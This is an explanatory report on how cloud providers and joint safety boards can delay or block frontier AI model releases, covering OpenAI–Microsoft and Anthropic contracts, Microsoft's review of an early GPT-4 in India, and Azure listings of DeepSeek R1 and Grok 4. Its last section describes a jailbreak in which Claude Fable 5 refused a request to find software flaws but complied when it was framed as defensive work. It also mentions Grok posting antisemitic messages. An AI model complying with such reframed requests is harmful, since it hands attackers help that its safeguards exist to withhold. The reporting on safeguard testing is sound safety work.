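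Under the new terms, OpenAI could offer its API, the service through which outside developers use its models, only through Microsoft's Azure cloud until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Exceptions included sales to US national security agencies. OpenAI could run ChatGPT and other non-API products on any cloud.

Exclusivity of this kind gives the host a formal veto over the use of other channels. It could also have let Microsoft block API sales of a model entirely by declining to host it on Azure, though OpenAI could still have put the model in ChatGPT. The companies did not say whether Microsoft had to host every model OpenAI wanted to sell, so it is unclear whether Microsoft was free to decline. They loosened the exclusivity in 2026, which weakened any such power.

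Microsoft also kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its engineers can therefore examine a model while preparing it for Microsoft's own products. The announcement did not require Microsoft's approval for OpenAI's launches, and the companies did not say how long before a launch Microsoft would receive a model. They had separately set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release.

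The agreement made it easier for OpenAI to get computing power from other suppliers, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. But OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, which kept Microsoft among its main suppliers for years.

The companies announced that OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria". This condition is the most relevant to releases, but it received little attention. It implies that publishing the weights of a model that doesn't meet the criteria would breach the agreement. The companies did not publish the criteria or say who applies them and whether Microsoft can waive them. If Microsoft alone can grant a waiver, it has a formal veto over some open-weight releases.

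Even then, the limit on capability may have had a commercial purpose. Anyone can run an open-weight model on a cloud that competes with Microsoft's, so releasing a powerful one would reduce the value of Microsoft's exclusive rights. The limit would protect those rights whether or not the model was dangerous. It would also have the effect of a safety rule, because the most capable models would stay on servers where OpenAI could withdraw them.

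### Anthropic's need for computing power

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It amended the statement on 2 and 10 November, and its shares were trading by 20 November (finanzen.at, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). The filings contain more about a frontier developer's dependence on its suppliers than any earlier public source.

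In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The commitments have grown quickly. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put the total at more than $417 billion in early 2026.

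Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion. At that rate, the payments due would slightly exceed a year's revenue. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford to delay a model for a short time. A long delay would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic would keep paying for computing while the new model earned nothing.

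The three large cloud providers account for at least $276.2 billion of Anthropic's total commitments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the original filing to $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November. Amazon's minimum is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. These minimums put Google at about 13% of the total, Amazon at 12% and Microsoft at 5%. Google's real share may well be higher, because Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's AI chips.

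Other suppliers include SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, so no single provider seems able to cut off all of Anthropic's future computing power. But these percentages measure money promised over many years, not which machines Anthropic will use to launch its next model. Amazon's Rainier campus is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, and losing it at short notice would hurt Anthropic far more than the 12% figure suggests.

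Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion under its Amazon contract by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference, and that it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. These terms mainly protect Amazon against losing a customer. They also make it expensive for Anthropic to leave after a dispute over a model, because it might have to pay Amazon for unused machines while renting replacements from another provider.

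Amazon would lose money too if it withheld machines, because the payments to all three providers are due only as they deliver capacity, according to Sean. If withholding machines also counted as a material breach, Anthropic could leave the contract. Amazon's power to stop a release therefore depends heavily on whether the contract lets it suspend service on safety grounds, and neither Mint nor NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports such a right.

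A provider could also apply pressure without suspending anything. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so a developer often needs more capacity than it has ordered, and a provider may decide who gets the spare machines. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", as Reuters reported. Anthropic competes for that capacity with companies that build rival models, including some of its suppliers. Slow delivery might delay a launch as effectively as an objection would, and outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate delay from an ordinary shortage.

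### Selling Claude through cloud catalogues

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude to their cloud customers. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's revenue for that half-year was $16.29 billion, so these sales brought in about $7.8 billion.

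If one provider refused to list a new Claude model, the effect on Anthropic would depend on how the $7.8 billion divides among the three providers and how many customers would switch to another cloud or buy from Anthropic directly. Some would find that difficult because they have already agreed prices, security rules and spending plans with one provider. But slightly more than half of Anthropic's revenue comes from outside the catalogues, so one provider's refusal would probably be a setback but not enough to block the whole release.

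If all three refused the same model, Anthropic would face a much larger loss. They would probably do so only if they shared a reason, such as clear evidence of a dangerous flaw or a government warning.

The fees give the cloud providers a reason to keep selling Anthropic's models. Reuters calculated that in 2025 Anthropic paid about $351 million in distribution fees on $2.16 billion of sales through cloud marketplaces, or roughly 16 cents per dollar of sales. In the first half of 2026, its fees to all channel partners, including the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. In the simple model of a gatekeeper's decision, these fees raise B, the gain from allowing a release.

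The cloud providers also have their own models to sell, which weakens their incentive to promote Claude. Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own AI, according to Hindustan Times. A provider could do this while still offering Claude, for instance by listing its own model more prominently in its catalogue. It can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which helps it compete but gives it no right to inspect a model's weights or test results before launch.

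### Shares and loans from Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Reports of how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic differ by $5 billion. Mint reports $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports $18 billion, citing Amazon's quarterly report. Hindustan Times adds a commitment of up to $15 billion to the $18 billion. Both versions total $33 billion, so they probably differ over whether one $5 billion payment has already been made.

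Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Together, Amazon and Google's investments and commitments total as much as $73 billion. Less than two years earlier, the FTC counted about $20 billion across all three partnerships it examined.

Amazon's percentage stake is less certain. Bloomberg calculated about 9%, counting the shares that would exist if investors converted all their notes and options. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, relaying TechCrunch, gives 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google after the share sale. Mint reports that the agreement caps Amazon's ownership at 12%. Different ways of counting shares may explain some of the gap, but none of these reports explains how a 14.7% stake fits under the cap.

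The disagreement has limited bearing on control. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. According to Mint, Amazon also has no board seat and no right to send an observer. Converting more notes into Class N shares would increase Amazon's share of the profits but give it no extra votes with which to oppose a release.

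Microsoft was also one of seven companies, including Google, that agreed to buy a total of $26 billion of Anthropic's Class N shares alongside the public sale, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). Microsoft has money in both Anthropic and OpenAI, sells computing power to both and builds models itself, so its motive for objecting to a release would be even harder to identify than Amazon's.

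Some of the promised money is conditional. Amazon will lend up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These conditions give the investors some power over Anthropic, but they favour releasing models. If Anthropic postponed an important model for further safety testing, it would risk missing a revenue target and losing the funding attached to it.

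The strength of this pressure depends on the size of the targets, which the published agreement leaves out. If Anthropic can easily meet them with its existing models, the condition will have no effect on a launch date. If meeting them requires a new model every few months, even a brief delay could be expensive.

The chipmaker Broadcom has a similar mix of roles. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the rent on its AI chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. The higher rate makes a breach more expensive, but it doesn't give Broadcom a right to approve Anthropic's products.

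### Which terms amount to a veto

According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it must decide when a model has had enough testing to launch, and warns that it may misjudge which capabilities to restrict. This is evidence that Anthropic makes the release decision itself, although it could hold the formal responsibility and still need a supplier's cooperation.

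The table classifies each term by what would happen if the developer ignored the cloud provider's objection.

| Term | What the cloud provider can do | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be consulted | State its view before the developer decides | Influence |
| Access to technical or business information | Learn about a model or the developer's plans | Access to information only |
| Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models | Study the models and build products with them | Access to information and technology |
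| Azure exclusivity under the 2025 terms | Prevent API sales through rival clouds | Formal veto over other channels |
| Capability criteria for OpenAI's open-weight models | Possibly object to publication of the weights | Possible formal veto over one kind of release |
| Supply of computing power | Delay or withhold machines, if the contract allows it | Possible practical veto |
| Place in a cloud catalogue | Refuse to list a model or list it late | Practical veto over one channel |
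| Funding tied to targets | Withhold money if the developer misses a target | Influence, mostly in favour of release |
| Shares without votes | Gain or lose money with the developer | Influence |

Computing power is the hardest entry to classify because its effect depends on timing. A provider that objects a year before launch leaves the developer time to find other machines, but one that withdraws capacity in launch week could delay the release, even if the developer later won damages for breach of contract.

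### What redactions and missing contracts conceal

The public version of the FTC report omits information that the companies had a right to keep confidential, and readers cannot always tell whether a redaction covers a price, a date or a condition on the developer's conduct. The CMA also removes commercially sensitive details from its published decisions. Staff at both authorities may therefore know of contractual rights that outsiders do not. But their published conclusions concern competition, and neither authority set out to judge whether a cloud provider could hold back a dangerous model.

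Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its S-1. Rijo reports that large parts of the commercial agreements among them are blacked out, including chip prices, the capacity units behind Amazon's funding and the revenue targets behind Google's. SEC rules allow a company to omit terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision. A right for Amazon or Google to stop the release of Claude models would almost certainly be material, so the redactions are unlikely to conceal one.

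That argument does not apply to contracts that Anthropic did not file. Rijo's list includes financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip lease and even two office leases, but no agreement to buy cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft or to sell Claude through their catalogues. A right to inspect, suspend or refuse a model would most likely appear in those agreements. Cloud providers' standard terms often let them suspend a customer whose activity creates a security risk or exposes the provider to legal liability. These terms are weak evidence of what Anthropic accepted, because a customer that has promised $110 billion can negotiate its own.

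Partners' filings fill only some of the gaps in Anthropic's prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with partners' SEC filings from 2026 and counted 18 relationships. Both companies named the relationship in four cases, only Anthropic did in eight, only the partner did in four, and neither did in two. This is a small analyst's own count, and it depends on treating an investment and a cloud contract with the same company as separate relationships. In one of its examples, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but investors could learn Akamai's name only from Akamai's filings.

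## Microsoft's reviews of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI

A contract shows what a gatekeeper may do, but not how carefully it examines a model or how it responds to a fault. Microsoft is a useful case because its financial stakes in the developers whose models it has reviewed differ widely. It owns a large part of OpenAI and builds products on OpenAI's models. It has no known stake of that size in DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or in xAI, which Elon Musk founded. If financial ties make gatekeepers lenient, as Coffee argued about auditors, Microsoft should have been most lenient with OpenAI.

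Far more is public about Microsoft's reviews of OpenAI's models than about its reviews of DeepSeek's and xAI's. Microsoft described the review process to the British government, a former OpenAI employee complained about it, journalists investigated it and witnesses discussed it at a trial in 2026. The evidence on DeepSeek and xAI is mostly Microsoft's announcements and press reports.

### How the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to work

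Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked AI companies to explain their safety policies. Microsoft's reply, *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (2023), described the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body through which Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed models before release. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, when no law required them to.

Microsoft and OpenAI first agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Staff at both companies then documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The documents could include results from adversarial tests and outside evaluations. The review also covered "model capability discovery", so the board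 was meant to learn what a model could do as well as whether it had known faults. Microsoft said the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft then carried out a second review without OpenAI. It examined the model inside the finished product, where it could add filters and measure whether they worked. Its AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, was independent of the groups that built the models and products. Microsoft took difficult decisions to its Responsible AI Council, led by company president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott.

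When it described the DSB, Microsoft did not publish the thresholds, name the board's members or explain what happened if the two companies disagreed, so it is unclear whether the board could forbid a release. Each company held a formal veto over the other if both had to agree, but the board had only influence if its role was to give advice.

The board could review Microsoft's products as well as OpenAI's, so OpenAI could use it to question a Microsoft launch. A cloud provider normally screens the developer's model, but here the developer could also screen how the provider used it. In the board's best-documented failure, Microsoft was the company that went ahead without a review.

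### The test of GPT-4 in India

In November 2022, Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot with members of the public in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* brought the test to wider attention in early 2023, after Microsoft had publicly announced the product. The article found that the chatbot, which it called "Sidney", had already shown problems like those users elsewhere were now reporting.

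Outsiders did not know for certain which model they were using. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* described the new Bing as using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Microsoft (2023) said in an April 2023 paper on its approach to the new Bing that the product launched in February 2023 and that GPT-4 was among the technologies behind it. Someone could therefore know that Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India without knowing that the test involved an unreleased frontier model.

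Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made that allegation to the New York Times in June 2024 (Roose, 2024). He said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian test contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, but did not stop Microsoft from introducing it more widely. More generally, he thought the company's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down.

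Kokotajlo heard the story from colleagues and didn't witness the events himself. He was also campaigning for more transparency at AI companies, had organised an open letter calling for it, and believed that advanced AI would probably cause a catastrophe. But he had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which makes it less likely that he invented the story.

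Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. After publication, Shaw said further research had shown otherwise. Bing had run "a small flight" (an experiment on a limited share of users) with results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

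The copy of the article on the website of the NZ Herald, a New Zealand newspaper, contains only Microsoft's denial, not the later correction. The newsletter Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* treated the test as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft denied it. To readers who saw either version but not the correction, a true allegation looked weak.

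Roose's updated article says Microsoft confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but the company's statement confirmed only some of them. Microsoft accepted that it had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the review came too late, but not that the board had done nothing. The board's later approval might mean that it examined the test properly and found it acceptable, or that it formally approved something it could no longer prevent. Microsoft did not publish the board's reasons or the date of its decision.

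Microsoft told the British government that the DSB's processes began in 2021, but Shaw said that a predecessor to the board had approved the launch in early 2023. Perhaps the companies set up the procedure first and gave the board its final form later. If so, the rules may have been less definite when the Indian test began than those Microsoft described in October 2023. Even so, the decision to seek approval afterwards suggests that both companies thought the test needed it.

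### What the investigation of April 2026 added

The New Yorker returned to the test in April 2026 in a long article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they conducted more than 100 interviews and drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

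Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarised the New Yorker's findings about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

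Madhyamam also wrote that OpenAI's leadership had not known about the test at the time. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from employees who did not tell their superiors. Whether the leaders knew matters for judging the DSB. If they knew and let Microsoft continue, they chose not to use whatever power the DSB gave them. If nobody told them, Microsoft had avoided the procedure altogether, and the DSB had no chance to act.

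The Madhyamam article wrongly places Microsoft's admission of the test after the New Yorker investigation. The updated version of Roose's article shows that Shaw had already made the admission in 2024, so the investigation did not force it. The investigation added an account of how OpenAI handled the matter internally.

OpenAI disputed at least part of this history. Windows Central, covering a report on Altman's dismissal, noted that he had been at the meeting but had not told the directors about the Indian test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. Nobody has published the meeting's minutes, which would be better evidence than recollections of what Altman left out.

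### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders, alleging that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission, and the case went to a jury in 2026. He had a commercial interest in the outcome, since xAI competes with OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's argument that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Musk's lawyers called witnesses who could describe OpenAI's safety reviews. These witnesses could be punished for lying, unlike Kokotajlo when he spoke to a newspaper.

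Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, gave the most direct testimony about India. She said Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing there before the DSB evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she thought the company needed to establish reliable procedures before its models became more powerful.

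Campbell's view is more useful than a claim that the test nearly caused a disaster. A company can break a safety procedure without harming anyone, and the absence of harm may make the next exception easier to justify. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert, made a related point about a different model. The Californian news site Piedmont Exedra reported him as saying that a non-profit board could not accept a release without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer had not witnessed the events and was giving an opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume.

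Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, testified through a recorded deposition. She compared making AI models to alchemy, meaning that developers had no settled way to test whether a model was safe. She also said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner was no defender of OpenAI's management, so her view that the board had improved carries some weight. It also means the early Indian test may be a poor guide to later reviews.

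McCauley's testimony, also recorded, was mainly about trust. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors had "real doubts" that they could believe what Altman told them, and described resistance to oversight and repeated crises. This is consistent with the New Yorker's account of how she heard about India, but does not independently prove it. A director who had lost confidence in the chief executive might remember an omission as more deliberate than it was.

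Toner had already said publicly in May 2024 that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported. She told a podcast, quoted by Fortune (2024), that the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had concluded that they "just couldn't believe" what he told them. Two of their successors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had rejected the idea that safety concerns made it necessary to replace Altman. That finding concerns the reasons for his dismissal and does not establish whether Microsoft and OpenAI followed the DSB's procedure in 2022.

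Microsoft mainly argued at the trial that the dispute had little to do with it. Its lawyers repeatedly reminded the jury that much of the conflict between Musk and Altman came before Microsoft was involved, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified for two and a half hours, much of it about the weekend of Altman's dismissal. Microsoft ran the Indian test itself, so it cannot use the same defence there.

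The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict settled a dispute over OpenAI's change from its original non-profit form, but it does not establish that the companies carried out every safety review correctly.

### The dispute over what the board had approved

People inside OpenAI disagreed about the DSB's approval on several occasions, including the Indian test. The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one. Neither company has released the approval documents, so the claim rests on journalists' reports of what participants remember.

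Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that on another occasion Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, probably referring to the same episode. Murati's answer is sworn evidence of what she believed, whereas Molo put his allegation to Schizer as an assumption, which is not evidence by itself.

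The disagreements concern different failures. In India, Microsoft used a model before the DSB had reviewed it. The DSB does seem to have reviewed the GPT-4 enhancements, but Altman allegedly misreported the result. In Murati's account, Altman also wrongly claimed that a model did not need review. Microsoft's commercial interest could explain the first failure, but the other two would be failures inside OpenAI. They suggest that the DSB depended on executives to bring models to it and report its decisions honestly, which is a weakness regardless of who owns shares in OpenAI.

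The table separates what a company has admitted, what witnesses have sworn to and what people have recalled outside court.

| Claim | Best evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India before the DSB reviewed it | Microsoft's second statement and Campbell's testimony | Microsoft admits it |
| The DSB approved the test later | Microsoft's second statement | Microsoft's word, without documents |
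| The DSB did nothing to stop a wider launch | Kokotajlo's account of what colleagues told him | Second-hand |
| OpenAI advised against the test | The New Yorker investigation, as Madhyamam summarised it | Reported, not admitted |
| Altman did not mention the test to OpenAI's directors | The same investigation | OpenAI's counsel rejected similar allegations |
| The DSB had approved one GPT-4 enhancement, not three | Hagey's reporting | Recollection, without published documents |
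| Altman wrongly said that lawyers had exempted a model from review | Murati's deposition | Sworn, but one person's account |

### How much the board could stop

The earlier criterion for a veto was what would happen if someone ignored the gatekeeper and went ahead. Microsoft went ahead with a test in India without the DSB's approval, and the only known consequence was that the DSB approved the test later. The DSB therefore had no more than influence on that occasion, whatever the companies had put in writing.

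The February 2023 launch of Bing Chat is better evidence of the quality of the reviews. Microsoft says a safety body had approved this release. It also told the British government that teams had tested Bing Chat extensively before the limited preview, first with OpenAI and then in the product. It did not mention the Indian test. IBTimes UK reported that within a week of launch, users found that Bing stopped responding properly in long conversations, and that Microsoft restricted them to five turns per conversation and 50 messages a day.

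Microsoft later listed limits on conversation length among its safety measures for Bing, but it imposed them after the public had found the fault. Windows Central's reporting indicates that users in India had met similar faults three months earlier. The reviewers either did not receive those users' complaints or did not consider them serious enough to delay the launch. The complaints may also have concerned answers from a different model, since Microsoft said that it had only "mixed in" results from the early GPT-4.

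OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft against launching Bing Chat so soon. This may be the same warning that the New Yorker described, or a second one about the wider launch. In either case, Microsoft went ahead even though OpenAI, which had made the model, wanted to wait. This is the reverse of what people who worry about commercial pressure on developers often expect, since they tend to see outside partners as the cautious party.

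It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. Microsoft described it as active in October 2023 and expected the process to evolve. The witnesses in 2026 mostly discussed it in connection with events in 2022 and 2023, so their testimony does not show that it has reviewed any recent model. Neither company appears to have announced that it has closed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group could now do much of its work without Microsoft. If the DSB no longer exists, Microsoft can still review OpenAI's models before using them in its own products, but OpenAI has lost a formal place to object to Microsoft's plans.

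### DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 on Azure

Microsoft alone decides whether to list DeepSeek and xAI models on its Azure cloud, and under what conditions, without review by a joint board. It already had a way to set conditions in 2023, when it told the British government that it had turned on its content filters by default for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The filters check a user's request and the model's answer and can block either, so Microsoft can add them without retraining the model.

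DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through problems before answering, on 20 January 2025. Microsoft added R1 to its Azure catalogue nine days later. It said it had red-teamed the model, run automated assessments of its behaviour and carried out security reviews. As with Llama 2, Microsoft turned on content filters by default, although customers could opt out. Its announcement gave no test results, so outsiders could not tell which faults it had found or how serious a fault would have to be to keep R1 off Azure.

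Microsoft could begin testing R1 as soon as the weights were public, so nine days may have been enough for a serious review. It also had less to decide than with GPT-4, because anyone could already download R1. Refusing to list it would have protected Azure's customers and reputation but would not have kept the model from other users. Listing it with filters may even have been safer for companies that would otherwise have run it without them.

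Microsoft took much longer to make Grok 4 widely available. xAI launched the model on 9 July 2025, a day after its Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. The Verge's Tom Warren reported that summer, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft's internal red-teaming had produced troubling results and that Microsoft was limiting access to selected customers. Microsoft listed the model more widely in late September, about eleven weeks after launch, again with its content filters.

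If that report is right, Microsoft had a practical veto over one release channel and used it to delay Grok 4 on Azure, though people could still use the model through xAI and X. The reporting is weaker evidence than Microsoft's admission about India, because readers cannot examine the test results or question the sources. The eleven-week delay could also have had other causes, such as price negotiations or the work of preparing the service. The posts on X had made Grok embarrassing for any company to sell, so Microsoft might have waited even if its own tests had gone well.

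### Whether Microsoft was stricter with outsiders

| | OpenAI's early GPT-4 | DeepSeek's R1 | xAI's Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake in the developer | Investor, cloud provider and user of its models | No comparable stake known | No comparable stake known |
| What Microsoft did with the model | Tested it in Bing | Listed it on Azure | Listed it on Azure |
| Review beforehand | None by the DSB | Microsoft's own tests | Microsoft's own tests |
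| Result | Test went ahead, with approval later | Listed after nine days, with filters | Reportedly restricted, then listed after about eleven weeks, with filters |
| Best evidence | Microsoft's admission and sworn testimony | Microsoft's announcement | Press report from unnamed sources |

These cases seem at first to support Coffee's prediction. Microsoft gave users access to GPT-4, its main partner's model, without the required review, but tested the two outside models before listing them. It wanted GPT-4 for a product that could compete with Google's search engine, and no single outside model in its catalogue was likely to matter as much.

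Microsoft's financial interests do not explain why R1 reached Azure in nine days and Grok 4 took about eleven weeks, since Microsoft had no large known stake in either developer. Protecting OpenAI from competition doesn't explain it either, because R1 was a serious competitor to OpenAI's models and Microsoft still listed it quickly. The simplest explanation is that Microsoft thought Grok 4 was more likely to cause trouble, and a competent reviewer with no ulterior motive might have thought the same.

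The testimony offers a little support for that. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell accepted that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this a "speculative opinion". If she was right, a fair reviewer would object to xAI's models more often, and stricter treatment of them would not show bias. But she was comparing the companies' general practices, not GPT-4 with Grok 4.

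The comparison would be unreliable even if the pattern were clearer, because the cases differ in other ways. The Indian test took place in 2022 and the Azure reviews in 2025, when Microsoft had more experience and regulators were paying more attention. Running a limited experiment in a search engine is also a different decision from selling a model to businesses. A fairer comparison would require knowing how long Microsoft took to review OpenAI's 2025 models, what it tested and whether it asked for changes.

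Three cases are also too few to rule out chance. Even if Microsoft's strictness had nothing to do with its stake, there would be a one-in-three chance that OpenAI, the developer in which it had the most money, received the most lenient treatment. With six developers, three of them close financial partners, the chance that the partners received the three most lenient reviews would be 1 in 20. That result would be some evidence that financial ties mattered, but only if someone had chosen the cases before knowing the outcomes. These three became public in part because a whistle-blower complained, a Chinese model caused a sensation and a chatbot praised Hitler, so they are unlikely to be typical of Microsoft's reviews.

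## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

Microsoft's reviews did not show whether a gatekeeper would act against a developer in which it had invested heavily. Amazon did so in June 2026, though perhaps without expecting the result. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US government. A day later the government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide. The public had been using Fable 5 for three days by then, so Amazon's screening became decisive only after the release.

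### From the advance notices to the shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it doubled the staff working on cyber misuse in the month before launch.

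Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company gave US officials several advance notices of the release and that they did not object. Anthropic later made the stronger claim that it had the government's explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Neither article cites a document recording that approval. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also lists the government among those who tried to break the safeguards in the weeks before launch, along with Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff.

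Amazon's researchers found a gap that those testers had either missed or not considered important. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security flaws in a piece of software, but it complied when the researchers worded the request as ordinary defensive work, which required it to find the flaws.

Jassy had a call with White House officials on Thursday 11 June about an unrelated subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that he raised the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day and reportedly stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

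At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. GeekWire counted Amazon among the five, but Axios' wording indicates that Amazon was not one of them. It is unclear whether the other companies had tested Fable 5 themselves or had only heard about Amazon's finding. Their calls were independent warnings only if they had done their own tests.

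Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called a meeting of White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Security researchers began testing Amazon's claims, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*. President Trump later approved the action, despite reservations about its effect on innovation.

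The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* relays Politico's account of about 24 hours of effort involving Bessent, Cairncross and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. But a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. to demand that the company take both models down within 90 minutes, and gave no details of the threat. Another source told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier warning. Both accounts could be partly true if officials first spoke about fixing a flaw and mentioned national security only at 1 p.m.

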